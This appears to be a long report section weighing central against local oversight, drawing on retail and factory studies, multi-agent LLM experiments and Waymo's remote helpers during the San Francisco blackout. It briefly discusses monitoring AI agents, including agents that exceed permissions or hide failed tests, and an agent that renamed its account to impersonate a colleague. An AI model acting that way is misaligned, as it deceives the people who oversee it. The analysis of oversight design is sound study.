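Before the software arrived, managers marked goods down whenever the stock looked likely to outlast the sale, and they kept doing so afterward. Each extra week of stock raised the probability of an override by about 0.9 percentage points in both own-store and franchise countries. This looks more like habit than local knowledge, but it explains only some of the overrides, which made up 39% of decisions even in Zara's own-store countries. The study doesn't measure whether individual overrides lost money, so the main evidence for the software is the pilot.

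Zara later changed what managers saw on the screen. In 2011 it began showing them the revenue measure that the software was maximising, which had no significant effect. In 2012 it added the same measure from a year earlier for comparison. Franchise managers' acceptance rate then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own stores, and by 15 points among the quarter who had followed the software least. By the winter of 2013, franchise countries had become much more alike. Zara made the change everywhere at once, so the estimate is less reliable than one from a randomised experiment. Still, the company apparently narrowed the differences among its managers without taking decisions away from them.

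*Automating the B2B Salesperson*, by Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, comes closer to measuring skill as the variance of a person's errors. The researchers trained a separate model of each salesperson at an aluminium retailer on that person's past prices. In a field experiment, when salespeople saw their model's price while preparing a quote and could adjust their own, profit on those quotes was 11% higher than in the control group.

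The model did not have the information a salesperson learned on the telephone, and it copied the salesperson's usual policy, good or bad. Its main advantage was applying that policy the same way every day. A company could likewise give each local overseer a model of their own past judgements. This would remove some of their errors without imposing a central standard or adding delay.

### Factories in a recession

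Retail sales of vodka and car parts are fairly steady. The best evidence on conditions that change suddenly comes from manufacturing. *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) compares firms that had given their plant managers more authority before the 2008 financial crisis with firms that had given them less.

The international sample had 1,330 firms in ten OECD countries. In 2006, interviewers asked plant managers how much they could invest without approval and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. In industries where exports then fell, sales shrank by 8.2% a year at firms with above-average delegation and by 11.8% at other firms. In industries where exports held up, the two groups did about equally well. About 8,800 American plants showed a similar pattern, with a difference of 3.5 percentage points.

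Turbulence matters in the model of Aghion and colleagues because headquarters has to infer a plant manager's decision from early results. Suppose a good decision leads to average sales growth of 6% and a bad one to 4%. If luck moves growth by up to two points either way, any result below 4% reveals a bad decision and any result above 6% a good one. Headquarters can then tell which it was half the time. If luck moves growth by up to eight points, headquarters can tell only one time in eight. (The paper's own formula gives higher probabilities, but they also fall as turbulence rises.)

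The net gain from central control in the model is

P(1 − α)k − C,

where P is the probability that headquarters can identify the decision, α is the probability that the manager's preferred option is also the most profitable, k is the cost of a wrong choice and C is the cost of obtaining the early results. Turbulence lowers P, which favours the plant manager. But a crisis can also raise k, because managers may resist closing projects and laying off staff, and this favours headquarters. The model can't settle which effect is larger. In the data, the effect of turbulence was.

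The break-even formula points in the same direction, because turbulence lowers persistence and so shortens the delay that a central office can afford.

Other explanations are possible, because the firms had chosen their own structures. Firms that delegate might have had better-educated staff, or more money to survive a slump. Fear of bankruptcy might also have made plant managers act more in the firm's interest, so delegating to them would have had fewer drawbacks. Aghion and colleagues controlled for many characteristics of firms and industries, and compared American plants within the same firm. They also checked the years before the crisis, when delegation brought no similar advantage.

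Aghion and colleagues also have some direct evidence for turbulence. In the American data, delegation protected plants in industries where the crisis led plants to add and drop products more often. Measures based on stock-market volatility gave similar results. This makes turbulence the most convincing explanation. But the study compares firms by their plant managers' authority, not by those managers' skill or how late headquarters learned of events. Aghion and colleagues also expect delegation to be the worse choice in many environments.

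Human judgement isn't always more useful when uncertainty is high. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, studied demand forecasts for about 1,888 products that a consumer-goods company sold through a large Chinese online retailer. People improved the software's forecasts most when the forecasts were long-term and uncertainty was low, and were least likely to help with short-term forecasts under high uncertainty. The plant managers could see events that headquarters couldn't, but a forecaster who sees roughly the same sales data as the software has no such advantage, and in a volatile market may mistake chance for a trend.

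### One price for every store

Many American chains centralise pricing even though local conditions differ widely and they have the data to show it. *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2017) examined the prices of 1,365 products in 9,415 food stores belonging to 64 chains. Stores in the same chain charged nearly the same prices regardless of local income or nearby competition. When 114 stores changed owners, their prices switched sharply from the old chain's to the new chain's.

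To estimate what this costs, DellaVigna and Gentzkow measured each store's price elasticity η, the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. In their model, the most profitable price is η/(1 + η) times the cost of supplying one more unit. A typical less price-sensitive store in a chain, with an elasticity of −2.22, should charge 1.82 times that cost, and a typical more price-sensitive one, at −2.81, should charge 1.55 times. Their prices should therefore differ by about 17%, but the actual difference was 0.4%. The median chain could have earned an extra $16.1 million a year, or 1.6% of its revenue, by adapting its prices to each store.

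Delay causes little of this loss. Neighbourhood incomes change slowly, so a head office could set a suitable price for each store from months-old data. These chains lose money because they charge the same price everywhere, but a single method can produce different decisions for different stores. Headquarters in the Ontario simulation applied one method to each store's own costs and sales. Similarly, a central office could judge all coding agents by one procedure that requires more testing for payments than for an internal dashboard.

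In interviews, industry insiders most often attributed uniform prices to managers' inertia and the fear that different prices would damage the brand. Competition may also give chains a good reason to keep prices uniform. RetailWire's *Should uniform pricing be the norm for large chains?* (2019) describes a Columbia Business School study of digital-camera sales in 1,600 local markets, which found that national prices can be more profitable for large chains that face competitors. If rivals respond to local price cuts with their own, a chain that adapts its prices will gain less than the $16.1 million estimate suggests.

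### Skill and delay in the different designs

None of these studies varies both skill and delay. Most test whether a person's judgement adds anything to a central rule, but they don't vary how old the rule's information is.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Evidence on skill | Evidence on delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kesavan and Kushwaha | Stores that followed or ignored overrides, at random | Net effect of errors and private knowledge | None |
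| Kesavan and colleagues | Forecasts with and without merchants' changes | Separates added noise from knowledge | None |
| Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer | Quotes with and without the salesperson's own model | Inconsistency within one person | None |
| Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca | Managers before and after changes to the screen | Habits, but not the cost of each override | None |
| Revilla and colleagues | Levels of human involvement and forecast horizons | Average human contribution | Horizon, the same for people and software |
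| Aghion and colleagues | More and less delegation, in calm and turbulent industries | None | Indirect, through turbulence |
| Aguirregabiria and Guiton | Managers' orders and simulated central orders | Upper bound on the managers' errors | One week, but only in the combined result |

The Chinese study doesn't measure the break-even delay, which depends on what happens when the centre's information is old and the local person's is fresh. Its forecast horizon resembles a delay, because a forecast for next month relies on information that will be a month old when the sales take place, but the people and the software had the same horizon.

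The car-parts retailer could measure this with one change to its experiment. In some stores, again chosen at random, the software would use week-old sales data. Comparing these stores with the rest would show the effect of the delay. To include skill, the retailer could first score each buyer on past forecasts, then compare the delay's effect in product lines run by strong and weak buyers.

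## Controlled experiments: groups of AI agents with and without a central checker

Researchers can give the same task to groups of AI agents with and without a central checker, keeping the models, tools and instructions the same. The experiments below show when a central checker helps and a little about how unequal skill affects the result. None of them varies how late the checker's information arrives.

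### Five ways to organise the same agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim, Gu and colleagues, most of them at Google, reports the largest experiment. The first version covered 180 configurations, each combining one model, one set of tasks and one way of organising the agents. A revised version covers 260, using six benchmarks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

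In the simplest arrangement, a single agent does the whole task. In the independent arrangement, three agents work in parallel without communicating, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. The centralised arrangement adds an *orchestrator*, an AI agent that assigns work to the three others and checks what they return, for up to five rounds. In the decentralised arrangement, three agents debate their answers for three rounds and settle on one. The hybrid arrangement has an orchestrator but also lets the agents message each other.

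The table shows how much better or worse three of the group arrangements did than a single agent. The changes are relative, so +80.8% on financial analysis means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
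| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −15% | −5% | −3% |
| Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −6% | −19% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can study a company's revenue while others look at its costs and competitors. Planning in Minecraft is harder to divide, because each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the diorite on the crafting grid and crafted the wall. In an orchestrated group, only the third agent did necessary work. The first researched the recipe, and the second checked the inventory, which every agent could already see.

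A company that already has many agents needs to compare the last two columns. Debate among peers did better than an orchestrator on four of the six benchmarks, but most of the differences are small. The last two rows are especially uncertain because each model attempted only 20 tasks on each of those benchmarks, so the margin of error for one model's success rate is about 20 percentage points either way.

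### What coordination costs

Kim and colleagues also counted turns, meaning rounds of reasoning and response by any agent. The success rates in the next table appear to cover only the first four benchmarks. The last column shows each arrangement's failure rate divided by the single agent's.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Turns per task | Extra turns | Error amplification | Failures relative to a single agent |
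|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The study's "overhead" figures measure extra turns, although one passage describes them as messages. Multiplying turns by messages per turn gives about 11 messages per task for each of the three arrangements in which agents communicate, so the hybrid groups needed far more turns without exchanging more messages.

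On average, an orchestrated group took almost four times as many turns as a single agent and succeeded about equally often. The agents used part of a limited reasoning budget to coordinate, so a group could have more information than a single agent and still do worse.

That budget may have been less equal than the researchers intended. Kim and colleagues report that every arrangement used the same average of 4,800 tokens (word fragments) per trial. But their settings limit a single agent to ten steps, while three orchestrated agents can take 45 in total, with three steps each in each of five rounds. Their figures for successes per thousand tokens also imply that orchestrated groups used about three times as many tokens. Some of the gain on financial analysis may therefore have come from extra computing.

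### What "error amplification" measures

The study's best-known finding is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while an orchestrator reduces this to 4.4 times. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a Google blog post about the study's first version, Kim and Liu (2026) describe error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, and they present it under the heading of architecture as a safety feature.

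The revised paper instead describes the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 as "trace-level" error amplification, which measures how much extra computation results from coordination failures between agents. Kim and colleagues estimate it from the tokens in the agents' records. A separate "task-level" measure divides a group's failure rate by a single agent's, and they put that at about 1.1 to 1.3.

A single agent failed on 53% of tasks, so even a group of independent agents that failed every time would have failed less than twice as often, not 17 times as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a more general limit. If n agents each do one part of a task and any uncorrected error spoils the result, the group can fail at most n times as often as one agent. For example, if three agents each make an error 10% of the time, the group fails 27% of the time, or 2.7 times as often as one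 agent. If an orchestrator catches half the errors, the group fails 14% of the time.

The trace-level figure is also hard to interpret as extra work. Independent agents have the highest value even though they never communicate, and the study records no coordination failures for them. They also took only 58% more turns than a single agent. Kim and colleagues found that the measure did not significantly predict success once they controlled for their other measures of coordination. Neither 17.2 nor 4.4 is therefore a sound basis for estimating how much harm a central overseer would prevent.

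The study's counts of particular errors are better evidence that checking works. Agents working independently lost track of something already established (context omission) at a rate of 24.1%. The rate was 11.2% with peer debate and 8.3% with an orchestrator. Logical contradictions fell from 16.8% to 11.5% with debate and 9.1% with an orchestrator. Checking reduced calculation errors less, from 23.2% to 18.3% with either method. Coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages, occurred at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid groups and 1.8% in centralised groups.

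So an orchestrator was somewhat better than peers at catching two of these three kinds of error. But it didn't succeed more often overall, probably because coordinating the work took effort that the agents could have spent on the task.

### A weaker formula after more tests

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts success from the model's ability, the task and how the agents are arranged. In the first version, it explained 51% of the variation among configurations left out of the fitting. After they added two benchmarks for software and command-line work, the share fell to 37%, or 41% with a different measure of the model's ability.

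They also report that the equation correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of configurations left out of the fitting. It did much worse on newer models. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, it predicted that the hybrid arrangement would be best at web research, but a centralised or decentralised group did better each time. With both Gemini models, independent agents also did slightly better than a single agent, contrary to the earlier pattern.

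Groups of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of tasks, according to the finding the researchers consider most robust. Their regression supports this less well than they suggest. The coefficient for the 45% effect, which combines single-agent success with the number of agents, does not pass their strictest test (p = 0.105). The coefficient that does pass shows that success is higher on tasks a single agent already does well.

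The 45% rule held in 15 of 16 pairings of a model with one of the two added benchmarks. But with only 20 tasks per score, a single agent that happens to do badly will often lose to the best of four groups by chance. Even if the rule is right, it covers only task completion. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time may gain nothing from an orchestrator's help and still need an overseer who can stop a rare but serious mistake.

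### Strong and weak models in one group

Kim and colleagues tested 13 further configurations that mixed stronger and weaker models on the web-research tasks, which is the closest their study comes to testing unequal skill. The table gives the success rates of centralised groups that used models from one company.

| Models | All strong | Weak orchestrator, strong agents | Strong orchestrator, weak agents |
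|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 34% | 21% | 19% |
| Anthropic | 43% | 42% | 37% |
| Google | 37% | 23% | 18% |

With all three companies' models, groups did worse with weak agents than with a weak orchestrator, but the differences between the last two columns are only two to five points, too small to be sure of with about 100 tasks each. A strong orchestrator clearly did not make up for weak agents. With OpenAI's and Google's models, groups of strong agents also had over a third fewer successes when the orchestrator was weak.

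The result for Anthropic's models is also uncertain because a chart elsewhere in the paper shows a success rate of 32% for the all-strong group, not 43%. If the chart is right, the group with the weak orchestrator did better than the all-strong group.

Decentralised groups coped better with unequal members than centralised groups did. On average, groups that mixed strong and weak models did two percentage points better than groups using only the stronger model. A debating group can outvote a weak member or persuade it to change its answer, but every answer in a centralised group passes through the orchestrator.

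This experiment compares different models whose error rates the researchers hadn't measured in advance, so it can't show how much variation in skill would justify central oversight. A better test would plant errors at known rates in some agents' work and compare one overseer for all the agents with a separate overseer for each.

### Errors that pass through the centre

An orchestrator can also spread mistakes. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an error passing between agents like an infection. In each step, an agent passes the error to a neighbour with probability β and corrects its own error with probability δ. An error that starts small will grow if

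βλ > δ,

where λ, the largest eigenvalue of the network, measures how closely connected the agents are. For n agents connected only through an orchestrator, λ is the square root of n. Suppose β is 2%. With 30 agents, the error dies out if agents correct it more than 11% of the time in each step. With 300 agents they must correct it more than 35% of the time.

In the experiments reported with the model, errors quickly reached nearly every agent in groups connected through a hub and accumulated more slowly in decentralised groups. Since λ is larger when every agent talks to every other, the slower spread suggests that agents were less likely to adopt a peer's error than an orchestrator's, or more likely to correct it, perhaps because they trust an orchestrator more.

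These results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues, because an orchestrator can both remove other agents' mistakes and pass on its own. Which effect is larger depends on how well it checks. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) suggests a way to find out before deployment. The method measures how each agent responds to an error in its input, then combines the responses to predict how strongly errors will spread through the system.

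All these groups are small compared with a fleet. Kim and colleagues tested up to nine agents and found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. In a test in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), five agents with three feedback loops did better than seven agents with five loops. One explanation the paper offers is that later agents tend to accept earlier agents' framing. Neither result shows how well one orchestrator would manage 300 agents.

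### Coordinating work and overseeing it

The orchestrator in these experiments coordinates the agents to complete the task and does not oversee safety. It checks their answers for gaps and contradictions, but not for signs that an agent has exceeded its permissions or hidden a failed test. The researchers also set the orchestrator to see the agents' work after at most three steps per agent, and the tasks mostly didn't change in the meantime, so delay could do little harm. The models are also out of date, including the newer ones that Kim and colleagues added as a check.

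Records of failed runs also show how early an overseer could intervene. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failures from six multi-agent systems, some of which had orchestrators. The original fault typically entered 18% of the way through a run, and the failure became visible after a further 67% of the run. In a 30-step run, the fault would enter at about step 5 and the failure would become visible about 20 steps later.

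In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool noticed a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. Wang and colleagues describe one agent that needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply.

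A monitor reading that record ten turns late could still have saved most of the run. The long gap between fault and failure usually gives a late overseer time to act, as long as the agent does nothing irreversible in between. But stopping the agent is often not enough. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, because in most of the others it would have repeated the same faulty plan.

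The language model Claude classified these failures, and the researchers compared its labels with human labels for 88 runs. In 37 of them, Claude placed the fault earlier than the step people had marked as decisive. The two kinds of label mark slightly different things, so the disagreement doesn't make either wrong, but the exact length of the gap depends on which one a company uses. The sample also contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch each other's mistakes in time.

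### Robots that make their own plans

Central planning can also fail because one planner has too much to consider. In *DynaHMRC*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) let simulated robots plan for themselves, in teams that combined up to four types of robot, including drones and robots with arms. They had to find scattered objects and pack them in a tray, sort coloured solids, or stack sandwich ingredients in the right order.

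In the DynaHMRC method, each robot has its own language model. The robots first describe their abilities, propose ways to divide the work and vote for a leader. The leader's plan guides the team, but each robot chooses its own actions based on what it can see. From time to time, the robots report back and the leader revises the plan. This resembles delayed sharing, with the leader in place of the centre.

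Yu and colleagues compared this with a central search program that sees everything every robot sees and tries out combinations of their actions. On the hardest packing tasks, the better planner depended on the team:

| Hardest packing tasks | Central search | DynaHMRC with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Two types of robot | 100% | 28% |
| Four types of robot | 0% | 56% |

A likely reason for the reversal is that the number of combinations of actions grows quickly as robots are added. If each robot has ten possible actions, two robots have 100 combinations at each step and four have 10,000.

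The researchers also changed the goal during some tasks, for instance by asking for an apple instead of a phone. In those tasks, the central search succeeded 56% of the time with two types of robot and 15% with four, averaged over the three kinds of task. DynaHMRC with GPT-4o succeeded 86% of the time with two types and 90% with four.

The evidence suggests that overload, rather than an outdated picture of the task, explains the central planner's results. The search program had current observations from every robot. With two types of robot, its success at packing was 67% on tasks of medium difficulty and 61% when the goal changed, so the change seems to have done little harm. Yu and colleagues give a similar explanation for the weakness of central planners that use language models. As the team grows, the planner has to read more text and loses track of the important parts.

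The comparison doesn't show that the leader made much difference. CoELA, an earlier decentralised method without an elected leader, succeeded 85% of the time with four types of robot and a changed goal. Many of the reported rates are simple fractions such as 4/9 or 11/18, so each probably comes from a few dozen runs at most, and a gap of five points could easily be due to chance.

Overload and delay are separate problems with different remedies. The central search already had current information, so faster reporting would not have helped. The remedy would have been to give it fewer decisions to make, for example by letting each robot choose its own movements.

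### The beer game

The beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, is the closest of these experiments to the retail evidence because it has both delays and separate decision-makers. Four players run the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a supply chain. Each week, every player decides how much beer to order from the next one up the chain. They share the goal of keeping total costs low, and they pay for both stored stock and orders they can't yet fill. They can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

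A shipment usually takes two weeks to arrive, and many players forget about beer that is already on its way. Suppose a wholesaler is eight cases short and orders eight. A week later the shelf is still empty, so the wholesaler orders another eight. The first delivery ends the shortage, but eight unwanted cases are still coming. Meanwhile, the distributor has seen orders for 16 cases and concludes that demand has jumped. Swings in orders grow this way as they pass up the supply chain, which is called the *bullwhip effect*.

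Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave each of the four roles to a language model. They compared the teams' costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. With no special help, teams of GPT-5 mini agents had costs 33% lower than the students', and teams using Qwen-3 4B, a much smaller open model, had costs 77% lower. The best set-up cut costs by 80%.

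Some runs were much worse than the averages suggest. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 over 30 identical games, but its worst game cost 8,644, well above the students' average. Long and colleagues call the underlying problem *agent bullwhip*. Even with identical customer demand, the agents' orders differed from run to run, and the differences grew up the chain and over time. These differences persisted when customers bought exactly four cases every week.

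*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also reproduces the bullwhip effect with language models and attributes it partly to short-sighted decisions. But its agents were more stable than human players. The two stability results come from different experiments, so a company can't assume its own agents will behave like either group.

Long and colleagues asked the model for each order 10 or even 100 times and used the most common answer, but the orders still varied widely between runs. This kind of voting cancels out independent errors but not a tendency that all the answers share, such as overreacting to an empty shelf. The same limit applies when a company has several copies of one monitor vote on whether an agent's action is safe.

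### Central information and central limits

Long and colleagues then added a central orchestrator that could see the whole chain and share information but made no decisions. When it told every agent the current week's customer demand, costs fell least for the strongest model, Qwen-3 4B (7%), and most for the older, weaker GPT-4o mini (38%). They fell by 18% for GPT-5 mini and 25% for Llama 4 Maverick.

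More information helped in some cases and hurt in others. When the orchestrator sent five weeks of demand history with an analysis, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse than with current demand alone. Sharing data about stock often made the swings worse. People seem to respond differently. As *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) recounts, Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue found in 2006 that sharing stock information reduced but did not eliminate the bullwhip effect among human players.

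A central limit on spending also reduced costs, by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. Each agent received a fixed budget, which stopped it from overreacting with huge orders. The reported saving for Qwen-3 4B is 3% in one part of the paper and 22% in another, perhaps because the limits differed. Like the ceiling in Arrow's resource problem, a budget lets the centre prevent the worst decisions without knowing this week's conditions. In one of these tests, though, the researchers set the limit at twice the total customer demand, which a real company would not know in advance.

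These results don't show at what delay central and local oversight would perform equally well. The shipping delays never varied, and the orchestrator always had current information about demand. It also never placed the orders itself, so there is no central arrangement to compare with the local one.

Both gaps would be easy to fill. The researchers could have the orchestrator place all four orders using information one, two or four weeks old, and compare the costs with those of agents that decide locally. They would also need a different pattern of demand, because in the standard game customers buy four cases a week for four weeks and eight a week from then on. A report four weeks late would be wrong in only four of the 25 weeks, which would make delay look almost harmless.

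### Central training for local agents

The largest improvement in the beer game came from training. Long and colleagues trained one Qwen-3 4B model on simulated games, using the experience of all four positions, and then gave each position a copy. Each agent still saw only its own part of the chain. Average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and the cost of the worst of 30 games fell from 2,847 to 1,353. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each position on that position's own costs, the team did worse than with no training.

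They conclude that training works when a company has information about costs across the whole chain. But in the version that produced their main results, the training also rewarded each decision according to that position's own later costs. The two methods therefore differed mainly in whether the four positions shared one model. A shared model learns from four times as many decisions and from every position in the chain, and either difference could explain the result.

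A company could train an overseer in the same way, on cases from every department, before giving each department a copy. The delay would then affect retraining instead of individual decisions, so how well this works would depend on how soon the lessons go out of date. They held up fairly well in the beer game, where the model had trained on demand that varied randomly around a fixed average but still did well when demand suddenly doubled.

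## Deployed fleets: robotaxis and their remote helpers

Waymo's robotaxis combine local and central decisions. Every car runs the same driving software, which makes nearly all decisions on board. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it can request guidance from a person in a distant office. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led to more of these requests than staff could promptly answer.

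### How a car asks for help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that if the cones at a construction site could mean that either of two lanes is closed, the car may ask a remote helper which lane is closed. The helper sees live video from the car's cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what its sensors detect, and can rewind the video. The helper can answer the question, tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path around the obstacle.

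The helper cannot steer or brake. The driving software checks each suggestion against current conditions and can reject or postpone it, for instance if a cyclist is about to enter the proposed path. Waymo has one tool that comes closer to remote driving. Specially trained staff can use it to prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at two miles per hour. By February 2026 they had used it only in training.

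Remote help for robotaxis is central oversight on request. Helpers share a common pool and respond to whichever car needs them, rather than watching particular cars. No car is therefore stuck with a weak overseer, as a department might be. But helpers learn only about the situations for which cars request help, and a car sends no request when its software misreads a situation with high confidence.

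A helper can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites federal investigators who found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a helper. The car's ability to reject bad advice did not prevent the violation.

### What the companies told Congress

US Senator Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026 to ask about their remote staff. Waymo replied that it had about 70 helpers on duty worldwide at any time and more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one helper for every 43 cars. About half of the helpers work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way signal delay of 150 milliseconds for the American offices and 250 for those abroad. Waymo told Markey that the whole exchange, including the helper's time to look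 and reply, takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

Markey's office criticises the companies for how widely their signal times vary and points out that no federal standard limits them. But when helpers are busy, signal time is a small part of the delay. A signal takes a quarter of a second to reach the Philippines, so a car that waits two minutes for an answer waits 480 times as long.

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its helpers step in. Without the number of requests and the time each takes, outsiders can't calculate how large a surge Waymo's helpers could handle. Seventy people could answer 420 requests a minute if each took ten seconds, but only 70 if each took a minute.

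### The San Francisco power cut

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. In some cases, a car sent a remote helper a request to confirm that it was safe to go.

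In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explains that cars wait for the answer to such a request. So the request worked like a request for permission, although helpers officially only give advice. This did little harm while answers came promptly. At about 5 p.m., the number of requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

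The city's side of the story comes from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and some of the mayor's messages to Waymo appear in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. Together with Waymo's filing, they give this sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Cars begin to meet dark signals, without notable problems by Waymo's account |
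| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power; city dispatchers start calling its emergency hotline |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to the helpers surge |
| 5:14 p.m. | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a disabled Waymo car stops on the way |
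| 5:28 p.m. | City staff first call the hotline about that car |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo about a car blocking a fire truck |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service; city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Reports peaked after Waymo had suspended its service, because cancelling new rides does not move a car that is already stuck.

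Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes these stops as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 Waymo cars drove in the area during those hours, so many of them must have stopped more than once. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car.

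Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of waiting for helpers. Even so, the city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and its staff probably left many unrecorded because they were busy with the emergency.

The blackout also overloaded Waymo's hotline for police, firefighters and dispatchers. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. These callers could have told Waymo which cars most urgently needed moving.

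### How a queue turns seconds into minutes

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose a company has 50 remote operators, each of whom can handle one request a minute. On a normal day its cars send 40 requests a minute, and hardly any of them wait. Then a power cut raises the number to 80. The operators can still answer only 50, so the queue grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 12 minutes.

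The delays last much longer than the surge. If requests then fall back to 40 a minute, the operators can reduce the backlog by only ten a minute, so they need another hour to clear it.

Chance alone would almost never cause this. If the cars' requests are independent and average 40 a minute, the number is typically within about six of that, so sharing one pool of operators normally works well. If the company instead had ten local teams of five, each receiving an average of four requests a minute, a given team would be overloaded about one minute in five, compared with about one in twenty for the pool of 50. But pooling doesn't help when requests surge everywhere at once.

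The backlog can also create new requests. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, observes that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. He suspects that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff would alone. In the example, suppose every 100 waiting cars cause five more requests a minute by blocking others. After 20 minutes, about 1,030 requests are waiting instead of 600, and a new one waits more than 20 minutes.

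The centre's delay was fixed in the break-even formula, but here it depends on how many agents need the centre at once. A common shock can also shorten the longest acceptable delay, because conditions change faster and persistence falls. A 12-minute wait that would be acceptable on a calm day may then be far too long. Turbulence also favoured local managers in the firms that Aghion and colleagues studied.

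The formula doesn't fit Waymo exactly, because a helper who finally answers sees live video. The answer is late, but it doesn't rest on old information. What the delay costs is the time the car spends standing in the road. Asking for confirmation is worthwhile only if

p · L > c · w,

where p is the probability that the helper prevents an error, L is the cost of that error, c is the cost of each minute the car stands still and w is the wait in minutes.

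A fixed rule for when to ask does not adjust for the waiting time, w. Waiting 12 minutes does 72 times as much harm as waiting ten seconds, even if c stays the same, and c rises in a traffic jam because the car may block an ambulance. If the company sent its cars the current waiting time, the software could limit its questions to the most dangerous crossings when waits are long.

A car can also wait somewhere less harmful. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that its trucks must remain safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Getting out of traffic is harder in a city where every lane is full, but it would reduce c without requiring more staff.

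### What Waymo changed and what it withheld

Waymo responded mainly by leaving more decisions to the car. The company's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that staff can now mark a region as blacked out, and that cars that receive this message no longer need to ask for confirmation at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also now alerts staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

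The change makes better use of the information each side has. The centre can recognise a regional power cut by comparing requests from hundreds of cars. Because the power cut may last for hours, the centre can send this information a few minutes late without much harm. The car is in the best position to detect who is entering a particular crossing, which changes within seconds.

It is also cheaper than hiring enough people for the worst day. In the queue example, the backlog never forms if the cars handle 30 of the 80 requests themselves. Answering all 80 would require 30 more operators, who would have little to do on a normal day. But marking a blackout helps only with blackouts. An earthquake could leave rubble on the streets as well as dark signals, and the cars would send new kinds of requests.

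At the hearing Waymo said it had also created a form of triage for operational problems. Triage makes less urgent requests wait longer and doesn't reduce the backlog. If eight of the 80 requests a minute are urgent and operators take those first, the urgent ones are answered almost at once. After 20 minutes 600 requests are still waiting, and a new ordinary request waits about 14 minutes instead of 12. Triage would have helped the ambulance only if Waymo had known which car was blocking it, which city staff were trying to report by telephone.

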